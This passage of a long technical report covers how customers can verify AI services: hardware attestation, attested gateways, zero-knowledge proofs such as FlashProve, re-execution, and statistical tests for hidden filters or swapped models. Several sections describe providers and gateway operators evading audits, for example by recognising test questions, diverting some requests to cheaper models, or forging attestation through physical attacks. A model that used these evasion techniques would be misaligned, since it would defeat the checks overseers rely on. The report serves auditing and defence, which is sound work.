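Tsyrulnikov says that even matching hashes do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. The software around the model could have replaced the answer and then hashed the replacement. The school has to trust that the measured code hashed the right data, which is another reason for somebody to read that code. A mismatch can also occur without tampering, since a service may hash the request in a different form from the one the customer sent. The provider should therefore state exactly which bytes it hashes.

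### Checking the evidence directly or through Intel

How Cohere checks an attestation depends on the processor. On AMD machines, the customer runs a program from Cohere, called a proxy, that examines the raw evidence. On Intel machines, an online service called Intel Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a signed token, and the customer's proxy checks only the token. Engineers call the AMD method the background check model and the Intel method the passport model, because the proxy accepts the token as a border officer accepts a passport, without seeing a birth certificate.

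| | AMD: direct check | Intel: token |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the processor's evidence | The customer's copy of the proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| How the customer knows it is recent | It contains the proxy's nonce | The token expires within a few minutes |
| Who examines the graphics chip's evidence | NVIDIA's service, with the proxy checking its signed verdict | NVIDIA's service |
| Who could wrongly accept a machine | Faulty software on the customer's side, or NVIDIA | Intel's or NVIDIA's service, or faulty software on the customer's side |

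The direct check involves fewer outsiders, but the customer's software needs an up-to-date list of acceptable measurements and firmware versions. Cohere's proxy downloads this list, called a policy, from a public repository. It installs a new version only after verifying a signature that ties that version to the official release process and a public log.

The token leaves less work for the customer. It also doesn't require trusting another company, because anyone who relies on an Intel processor already trusts Intel. But it adds an online service that could make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. Intel offers customers evidence that each part of the service ran unmodified code in a TEE. This evidence would help against a rogue employee who runs the service, but not against Intel itself, which also made those TEEs.

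With either method, a pass means only that the evidence satisfied a policy, and a lax policy could accept an outdated or incomplete filter. Customers can check that the published policy was the one used by comparing its hash with the policy hash in the result. Somebody still has to read the policy and decide whether it is strict enough.

### The graphics chip

Large language models run most of their calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), which a processor's attestation does not cover by itself. A GPU needs its own signed evidence that it is genuine, is running approved firmware and has its protected mode on. Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the processor, and his draft forbids services from presenting them as proof that the GPU was in protected mode.

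The processor's and GPU's reports must come from the same machine. Otherwise, a provider could attest a processor in one building and an idle GPU in another, then run the model on an unprotected chip. Cohere combines the evidence from both chips, and its *Security Model* describes an authenticated and encrypted link between them.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), measured how much a TEE slows down a chat, using a prototype that attested an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, at loads typical of a chat app, the slowdown was about 28.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.6% for one with 8 billion. With a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs, the TEE added less than 1% to the waiting time. For a large commercial model, users would mainly notice the delay at the start.

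### Gateways that read the messages

Many developers use a gateway to reach several providers through one account. The gateway ends the developer's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it handles every message unencrypted.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a dishonest operator of one of these gateways, which the paper calls API routers, could do. It could copy passwords or change the commands a model sends to a coding agent. It could also misbehave only in certain conversations, so that an auditor's test messages would reveal nothing. An operator could add its own filter or system prompt in the same way. Receipts such as those in AEX do not solve this if the dishonest gateway signs them.

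Xie and colleagues propose attesting the gateway too. Their system, AEGIS, runs the gateway's message handling in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and leaves billing, logins and the choice of provider account outside. The program in the TEE forwards the text of each request and answer byte for byte, and can send requests only to addresses fixed in its measured code.

Before using AEGIS, the customer has the source code reviewed, rebuilds it and saves the resulting measurement. The customer's software also confirms that the operator entered the release in a public log. At the start of every session, a small program on the customer's computer verifies the gateway's attestation and sends nothing if a check fails.

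Some other attested gateways sign the answer and let the customer check it afterwards. On OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* web page, for instance, users paste in the signed data that came with an answer. A later check can show whether a filter ran, but an untrustworthy gateway would already have read the question. A coding agent may also act on the first part of a streamed answer before the signature arrives.

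Xie and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. All four worked on an ordinary gateway, and AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added about 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same program outside a TEE added 3.7 milliseconds, so the TEE accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds, and opening a session took 12.

The central program is only 851 lines long, so a review is realistic. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two AI coding agents to find them. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is promising for customers who cannot read code, although a clever operator would probably hide a fault better than the researchers did.

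The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can sometimes reveal part of the text. Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest. AEGIS can give customers good evidence that the gateway added no filter, but the provider can still apply filters of its own.

### Who is left to trust

Every check depends on the chip maker, which controls the certificates that distinguish a real TEE from a fake one and supplies firmware that outsiders often cannot read. Cohere's *Security Model* states that some low-level components from hardware and cloud companies are closed source. Attestation can show that such a component is genuine and identify its version, but customers cannot inspect what it does.

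Cohere's customers still have to place some trust in the cloud company, although Cohere lists it among the parties they do not have to trust. Cohere's AMD service runs on Microsoft's Azure, where firmware supplied by Azure runs the virtual device that records the measurements of the customer's system. Biderman and colleagues also used Azure, and said that their demonstration required trust in Azure because its machines run closed-source software. Attestation also cannot stop a cloud company from switching a service off.

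The build system matters even if the build is reproducible. If everyone compiles the source with the same compromised tool, they will all get the same compromised program and their hashes will match. Using independently made tools reduces this risk.

The provider often also writes the verifying software. Cohere's web app shows a green shield beside an attested model, but the company warns that the shield isn't tied to the customer's own connection. Customers should instead rely on a copy of the proxy that they run themselves. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* says that using the proxy Cohere hosts for demonstrations means trusting Cohere again. It also recommends using a fixed version of the proxy for serious use. Otherwise, an automatic update could replace the program meant to check the provider.

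### Physical access to the machine

The provider being checked may own the machine or employ people who can open it. TEE makers do not promise to protect against everything someone with physical access could do. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* (2026), NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". Intel and AMD have similar exclusions.

Researchers have shown that these exclusions matter. AMD's December 2024 bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access interfere with a protected system's memory. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity. Researchers announced more physical attacks on Intel and AMD systems in September and October 2025. One of these, TEE.fail, affected both companies' latest products, and its researchers told readers in a passage quoted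 by SecurityWeek that it also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation. On some machines, a successful attacker could forge attestation reports, so a customer's checks might pass even though the protection had failed.

The vendors did not change their position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for the September attack because it fell outside the published threat model, the list of attacks that the product is meant to resist. Intel likewise said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained out of scope. AMD also called another physical attack, which it disclosed in August 2026, out of scope, but *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware fixes that the company had released since November 2025 as an extra precaution.

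Firmware cannot fully fix the main weakness behind the 2025 attacks. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) says a full fix would require changes to the processor's memory encryption, considers it unrealistic to wait for them, and suggests also checking who runs the machine. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the user's software compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. If they match, the machine belongs to that organisation and not to someone with a server at home. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

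AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. Intel expects other organisations to use its scheme too, but it works only with Intel chips. Sakurai's works with processors from several makers.

An ownership certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. SecurityWeek reported that the people who discovered the September 2025 attack thought rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians or law enforcement might carry out such an attack. Somebody could also tamper with the memory before it reached the data centre. Sakurai's design relies on the organisation's own security to prevent all of this.

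The certificate helps most if the provider rents its machines, because the provider would then need someone at the cloud company to help it attack the TEE, and the cloud company has a reputation to protect. If the provider runs its own data centre, the certificate only confirms that the machine is held by the party the customer wanted to check. Attestation can still catch a forgotten setting or an unapproved edit to the measured code, since neither involves a physical attack. It is weaker evidence when a large company has a strong reason to hide a filter and can open the machine whenever it likes.

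## Cryptographic proofs and re-execution without trusted hardware

Attestation requires users to trust the chip maker and anyone who can open the machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need because it verifies the calculation itself, whichever computer performed it. A provider can use one to prove that a model or classifier with secret weights produced a particular output, as in Kroll and colleagues' method for secret rules. This is now possible for large language models, but it still takes a lot of computation.

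### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider says it multiplied two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, A and B, and got C. Repeating the calculation takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A user who has all three matrices can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes only 75 million, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ.

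In a tiny example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The user picks r = (1, 10):

- B × r = (65, 87)
- A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)
- C × r = (239, 543)

The results match. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the last line would start with 249 and the user would notice. But a provider that knew r in advance could change 19 and 22 to 29 and 21, which also gives 239. The provider must therefore commit to its answer before anyone picks r. In practice, software can derive the random numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones.

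A proof about a model whose weights are hidden from the user needs more complex mathematics. But it relies on the same principle that a few random checks can expose an error in a very long calculation.

### Anthropic's FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a reseller that swaps in a cheaper model or an attacker who alters the answer. It works in four steps:

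1. The provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. It does this once per model.
2. The provider runs the model in the usual way and sends the answer.
3. Afterwards, separate hardware recalculates the answer, records the intermediate steps and produces a proof that they used the committed weights.
4. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the model's input and the answer. It needs an ordinary processor but no GPU.

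Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The work of proving grows with those 17 billion weights, not all 400 billion (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The test used one Nvidia H100 chip and 24 processor cores, and each request filled a window of 1,024 tokens.

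| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request by itself | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds each |
| Proving speed for 24 requests | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Verifying a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

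Extra threads hardly speed up a single check, so a user with many proofs can save time by giving each thread a different proof to check. At that rate, 24 threads could verify 1,000 proofs in roughly 15 minutes.

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the window, and most of those may be tokens the model read rather than generated. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical report, states that each proof in the main test checked only the first output token. Anthropic also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. The rate for checked reply tokens alone was about 39 a second.

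Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. But the vLLM time covers only reading the requests. Models take more GPU time to write a token than to read one, so the ratio would probably be lower for a long answer.

Even so, this is a large improvement. In 2023, after Twitter released part of its ranking code, Daniel Kang and other researchers proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the company ranked posts with the algorithm it claimed to use. Ranking models are much smaller than today's language models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described the best proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3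 hours to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens with Maverick, and the proof was 93.6 GB. VerInf ran on a much smaller computer, which explains part of the difference in speed, and it proved a somewhat different task.

### What the prototype leaves out

Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). One limit is its window of 1,024 tokens, which a long system prompt could fill by itself. The method in general allows larger windows. The start-up Attestable announced a rival system with a 16,000-token window in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

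FlashProve also uses different arithmetic from most live services. Anthropic started with a version of Maverick whose weights a third party had reduced to 4 bits each, and converted it to integer arithmetic. Integers add up to the same total in any order, which avoids the rounding disputes that can arise when a user reruns a classifier. But if the provider serves the model with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the two versions may occasionally choose different words. The proof could then fail even though the provider answered honestly.

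The main test checked that the output token was the one the model scored highest. Chat services often choose at random among several likely tokens instead, so the provider would also have to prove that it made the random choice properly. Otherwise it could keep drawing until it got a token it liked and claim that the result was random.

The proof comes after the answer, so it cannot protect a user who acts immediately. If an attacker inserts a harmful command into an answer, the user may run it several minutes before the check fails.

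Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Two programs verify FlashProve's proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference version in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

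Users can reduce this risk by also running a disputed proof through the Lean program. The software that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee, but this is mainly a risk for the provider. A mistake in that software could leak information about the weights, but it should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

### A rough price for proving a filter

Anthropic has published no test of FlashProve on a moderation classifier, so the work needed to prove one has to be estimated. Checking a whole reply took Anthropic no longer than checking one token, which suggests that limiting a filter's verdict to a single token saves almost nothing. The proof still has to cover everything the classifier read. The savings come from the classifier's smaller size and from giving it less text to read.

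The estimates below assume that proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights used per token, that the provider proves 24 requests together, and that an H100 costs $3 an hour.

| Model | Weights used per token | GPU time per 1,024-token request | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (measured time) | 17 billion | 9.3 seconds | 0.8 cents |
| A classifier the size of Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 4.4 seconds | 0.4 cents |
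| A classifier the size of Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 2 billion | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 cents |

The larger classifier, with 8 billion parameters, would take about half as much computation to prove as Maverick. If the main model instead used 100 billion weights per token, proving the classifier would take about 8% as much computation as proving the answer.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, since some of the work may not shrink with the model. FlashProve would also need changes first, because its prototype works only with mixture-of-experts models (Blanco, 2026), and Qwen3Guard is not one. A classifier that reads a long written policy might not fit in the window.

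A service with 1,000 messages an hour would need slightly more than one H100 running continuously to generate proofs for the 8-billion-parameter filter. A bank could afford this, but the cost per message is roughly 20 times the 0.02 cents that the enclave added in the proof-of-guardrail experiment.

The provider could save money by proving its verdicts on only a sample of messages. It would first commit to every message and verdict, and the customer would then choose the sample at random. If the provider had recorded the wrong verdict for 5% of messages, 60 proofs would cost around 25 cents and have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one wrong verdict. If only 0.03% of verdicts were wrong, as with the original Fable 5 safeguard, the customer would need about 10,000 proofs for the same chance.

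These proofs would show what verdict the committed filter gives, but not when the provider ran it. A provider could skip the filter, record every message as allowed, and later produce valid proofs for every message the filter would have allowed. The proof would fail only for messages the filter would have blocked. This is probably good enough for a school, since those are the messages it cares about, provided its sample includes some of them.

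A provider could also prove how accurate a secret filter is. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving a private model's outputs on test data and packaging the results as evidence of its accuracy or bias. A provider could use public test messages to prove how often its filter flags harmless text in different dialects, without releasing a copy that people could use to practise evading it. The provider would have to use the same commitment for the test and the live service.

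### Which statement the provider proves

A proof about a model's weights does not show which safeguards the provider applied. For example, if Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, a proof that those weights produced an answer would look the same for both, although Mythos has fewer safeguards.

The system prompt is easier to cover with a proof because it is part of the model's input. Users need that input to check a FlashProve proof, so a chat provider would have to show them the whole rendered prompt. To keep part of the prompt secret, the provider would need to extend the proof so that users could check it with only a hash of the prompt.

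A filter needs its own part of the proof. For an answer that passed a filter on requests, a provider might prove the following statement:

- The weights behind commitment W produced this answer.
- Their input was the system prompt with hash P, followed by the user's message.
- The classifier behind commitment F, given the same message, returned "allowed".

The user would look up P in the log of published prompts and compare F with the filter the provider had declared. If the filter blocked the message, the provider would prove only the classifier's verdict, since there would be no answer to prove.

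This longer statement would support the claim that both the prompt and the filter were present, but the provider could still run a second classifier and leave it out. Anthropic's proposals for regulators have a similar gap. A company could prove that its chips had answered certain requests, but this would not rule out that it was also training another model.

### Rerunning requests instead of proving them

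An auditor who has the weights can repeat the calculation. Rerunning one request in 100 adds about 1% to the computing bill, while proving the same sample at FlashProve's measured overhead would add roughly 70% to 95%.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a re-execution design for data centres. Devices on the network cables capture the traffic independently, which makes it harder for the operator to leave out requests it wants to hide. The operator is committed to the records before anyone draws a sample, and computers with no outside connection then rerun the chosen records. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, in case they mature enough to become the better choice. The design also aims to check the software around a model, which could include its filters.

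The auditor needs the weights, the full prompts, the settings and the users' messages, so both the provider and its users have to trust the auditor with private material. Rounding can cause small differences here too, unless the provider uses software that always calculates in the same order, and such software is usually slower.

Pal and colleagues devised a scheme that avoids rerunning users' requests. A trusted party runs a model once on many short sequences of tokens and publishes the scores the model gives each possible next token. The user then hides one of these sequences, usually three tokens long, at random positions in a prompt, in a way that does not affect the answer. The user encrypts the combined prompt, the provider runs the model on the encrypted text, and the user compares the scores for the hidden tokens with the published ones.

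The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on nearly every token. With a prompt of 100 tokens, it would have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing the three test positions. If it left out one random token, it would still pass 97% of the time but save almost no computation.

The test can detect small changes to a model. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between the two sets of scores. The total never exceeded 10.9 when they ran the same model under different conditions, but it was at least 471 after a single step of extra training and at least 3,499 when the weights were stored in 8 bits. They recommend treating the model as different if the total is above 15 to 20.

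| Method | What the checker needs | Whom or what the user trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | The commitment, input, answer and proof | The mathematics and the verifying software | 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time |
| Rerunning a sample | The weights, settings, full prompts and messages | The auditor | Running the sampled requests again |
| Hidden test tokens | The published scores and the provider's scores for every token | Whoever computed the published scores, and the encryption | The encryption, plus a few extra tokens |

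The hidden tokens work only if the weights are public, so they cannot help with Claude or a secret filter. The encryption also slows the model down considerably and stops the provider from reading the messages to screen them in the usual way. The scheme would suit a school that wants to run an open classifier such as Llama Guard on a rented computer without letting the computer's owner see what pupils write. The school would decrypt the verdicts and block the messages itself.

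## Testing a service from outside

The methods described so far require the provider to publish, sign or prove something. FlashProve, for instance, can prove which weights produced an answer, but only the provider can create the proof. A user whose provider offers nothing can still send questions and study the answers. These tests can reveal what the service refuses, whether it treats two accounts differently, whether it has changed since last month, and whether its answers resemble those of the advertised model, but they rarely reveal the cause of a difference.

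### Comparing answers with a reference

A basic test has four steps:

1. Write a fixed set of questions. Some should cover subjects where a restriction seems likely, and some should be harmless, as a control.
2. Send each question many times from at least two accounts, because answers vary by chance and providers restrict some accounts more than others. Keep settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, the same throughout.
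3. Send the same questions to a reference. This could be an open-weight copy of the model, the same service at an earlier date, or another endpoint, meaning another address where software can reach the model.
4. Count the refusals in each set of answers and calculate whether chance could explain the difference.

Suppose one account gets 4 refusals in 50 tries at a question, and another gets 14. If the service treated both accounts alike, each would get about 9 refusals and 41 answers. A chi-squared test squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results, which gives 2 × 5²/9 + 2 × 5²/41, or about 6.8. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high slightly less than 1% of the time.

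That result looks convincing for a single question, but less so when it is one of 40. With a 5% limit, a tester who compares 40 questions should expect about two false alarms from an honest service. Dividing the 5% by 40 gives a stricter limit of 0.125%, which this result would not meet. The tester should then send that question again, perhaps 200 times from each account, and judge only the new answers.

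The restrictions a test can reveal also depend on what the service is compared with. An open-weight copy of the model shows how it behaves without the provider's filters, but closed models such as Claude have no such copy. Comparing the service's responses with those from an earlier date can reveal a change, but not a restriction that was there from the start. Comparing it with another endpoint may miss a restriction because both endpoints have it.

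### Repeating the questions over time

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, which compares new results with those from earlier dates. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. Every two weeks, the system asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the pages. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 3.9%.

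AI Watchman found changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two abortion pages, which raised its refusal rate for that category from 0% to 20%.

Two pages out of ten is weak evidence of a change, because if two refusals fell at random among 20 answers, ten from each round, both would land in the later round 24% of the time. GPT-4.1's abortion refusals had risen too, so Dai and colleagues sent it four pages 100 times each.

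| Wikipedia page | Regular round | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

Anyone who asked about anti-abortion movements only once could easily have concluded that GPT-4.1 didn't refuse requests about the page. The reruns show that refusals were common in September, but not how much had changed since August, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times then. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals had probably increased. They mention a Texas abortion bill from the same week as a possible reason, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

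Counting only explicit refusals also misses evasive answers. In the other 12 reruns of the "Abortion" page, GPT-4.1 neither repeated the text nor explicitly refused.

### Detecting a swapped model

A service may also answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the cheaper model may refuse different requests.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap test for this. Each of its five questions asks the model to pick something from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so one may pick 7 much more often than another. The tester collects 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint, which only has to be done once, and 50 per question from the service under test.

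A chi-squared test on each question then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two endpoints behave alike. The tester combines the five p-values as follows:

- T = the average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the five questions
- combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If four questions have p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the fifth has 0.0001, T is about 636 and the combined p-value is about 0.0005. Averaging the p-values would give 0.44 and hide the one question that separated the models.

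The test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four advertised models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the reference answers cost at most 96 cents.

A failed test doesn't prove that the model was swapped, however. Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. DeepSeek Flash then failed at least 99 audits in 100 after changes as small as an instruction to answer directly. This sensitivity could help someone find an undeclared system prompt, but not reliably, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every audit under some much larger changes. Questions about colours also wouldn't reveal a filter for violent content, because they would never trigger it.

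### Services that evade the tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that try to avoid detection. They call a provider honest if, for every question users might send, its service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the advertised model. A tester sees only a sample of questions and answers, so a provider can cheat in several ways.

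A provider can use a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights in fewer bits. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish quantised models' answers from the originals', but the classifiers did no better than chance. In earlier work, classifiers trained the same way had distinguished different models about 98% of the time. Exam-style benchmarks also helped little. On one of them, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

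A provider can also use the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tried to detect this with model equality testing, which counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. The test compares the average agreement within each set of answers with the agreement between the two sets. To see what chance would produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is also its false alarm rate for a service that uses no substitute.

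An audit-aware provider goes further. It recognises well-known test questions, answers them with the real model and gives everyone else the substitute.

Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, are much better evidence than text because even quantisation changes them. But they also vary somewhat between computers, and the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison. Providers can also withhold log probabilities, and Anthropic's API offered none in March 2025.

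For these reasons, Cai and colleagues favour TEEs. Attestation identifies the software and weights, so a provider gains nothing by recognising test questions. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, a TEE reduced tokens per second by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They think the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt the hardware. The physical attacks of autumn 2025, which came after they wrote, weakened the case for TEEs.

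Output tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the problem that honest services also produce different outputs, because they choose their own temperatures and default system prompts. When its developers adjusted model equality testing and another older test to tolerate this variation, neither detected a service that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

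API-TAIL runs the advertised model on the tester's own computer and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for differences that affect every answer. Finally, it counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely, because a substitute model tends to produce a few of these. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In one of the other three settings, it never detected the substitution. API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so it cannot check Claude.

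API-TAIL could also miss hidden restrictions. It is designed to ignore a default system prompt, which it treats as legitimate variation, so a service could pass while adding an undeclared instruction to every request.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a tool that estimates the share of requests a service diverts to another model and tries to identify that model.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

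The best evidence that such swaps happen concerns unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official services are unavailable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model but differed from the official version by an unusual amount.

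Testing error is unlikely to explain this many failures. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, which would mean less than one false alarm among 24. It missed 5% of swaps.

It is harder to say what the resellers were running instead. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small would probably have done much worse. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which would not obviously save a reseller money. Added system prompts may have confused some of the matches, as they did in Miao and colleagues' test.

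Gemini 2.5 Flash was the closest match at all three services that advertised it, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37%. Checking only the model's identity would not have revealed this drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

The resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave less harmful answers to harmful requests. In one test its answers scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 on the official service. A hidden filter could have caused this, but so could a model too impaired to give useful instructions.

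These results cover three services between September and December 2025, so they don't show how common swaps were at the other 14. Within the sample, higher prices did not come with better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some of the test questions every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change models at any time.

### Whether the filter or the model refused

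Even a refusal that appears every time may come from either the filter or the model's training. In the paper *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to the same model behind two different filters to measure how misleading the total number of refusals can be.

| | Refusals per 100 requests | From the filter | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 100 | 99 | 1 |
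| Second filter | 91 | 0 | 91 |

The model produced all 91 refusals, and the second filter received nothing it could assess. Someone who saw only the totals would miss this and think both filters worked well.

Because the researchers ran the filters, they could tell exactly which refusals came from a filter and which came from the model. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. The evaluator counts the answers that match this message word for word, and any other refusal must come from the model.

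This split shows whether the filter or the model stopped a request, but not how much protection the filter added, because the model might have refused many of the 99 blocked requests anyway. To find out, an evaluator has to send the same requests with the filter switched off.

An outsider can't switch the filter off and doesn't know what message it returns. The provider may have worded that message like one of the model's own refusals. Error codes are usually a sign of a filter. Dai and colleagues received the error "Content Exists Risk" from DeepSeek, and an "Invalid prompt" error from GPT-5 that OpenAI had not documented.

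The reasons a model gives in prose are less reliable. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

If the model has open weights, the tester can send the same request to a copy with no filter. If the copy always answers and the service always refuses, a filter or system prompt is a more likely cause than the published weights alone. If the copy also refuses, its training is enough to explain the refusal, though the service may also have a filter. The comparison matters particularly for Chinese models, because developers have trained political censorship into the weights of some of them, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) notes.

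Outsiders can sometimes also identify the filter. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked out which open classifier a test service used.

### How many requests a rare restriction takes to find

If a restriction affects a share s of all requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, a tester needs n = log(0.05) / log(1 − s) requests, or about 3/s when s is small.

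| Share of requests affected | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.03%, Anthropic's forecast for the hidden Fable 5 safeguard | 9,985 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

The first row assumes a random sample of everyone's requests, which no single customer has. In the passage Willison copied, Anthropic expected the effects to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests, and nine requests from one of them would have been enough to detect it. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower. But a cookery website could have sent a million requests without triggering the safeguard.

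Targeted questions are much more efficient than untargeted ones. A tester who suspects a restriction on AI research can ask about training language models. If half of such questions trigger the restriction, asking five gives a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. But the tester has to guess the right subject, and an undeclared restriction may concern something they never thought to ask about.

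Testers can also meet a restriction without noticing it, because a weakened answer is less obvious than a refusal. Suppose the hidden safeguard cut the share of correct solutions to a set of research problems from 80% to 60%. A tester would need about 80 problems on each side of the comparison for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. They would also need an unrestricted version of Fable 5 for comparison, which the public did not have. With random requests, the drop would be practically undetectable, because a 20-point drop in 0.03% of answers lowers the average by only 0.006 percentage points.

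By the same formula, a tester who sends 1,000 random requests and finds no restriction can be 95% confident that any restriction affects less than about 0.3% of such requests. That limit is ten times the rate Anthropic forecast.

### Providers that recognise an audit

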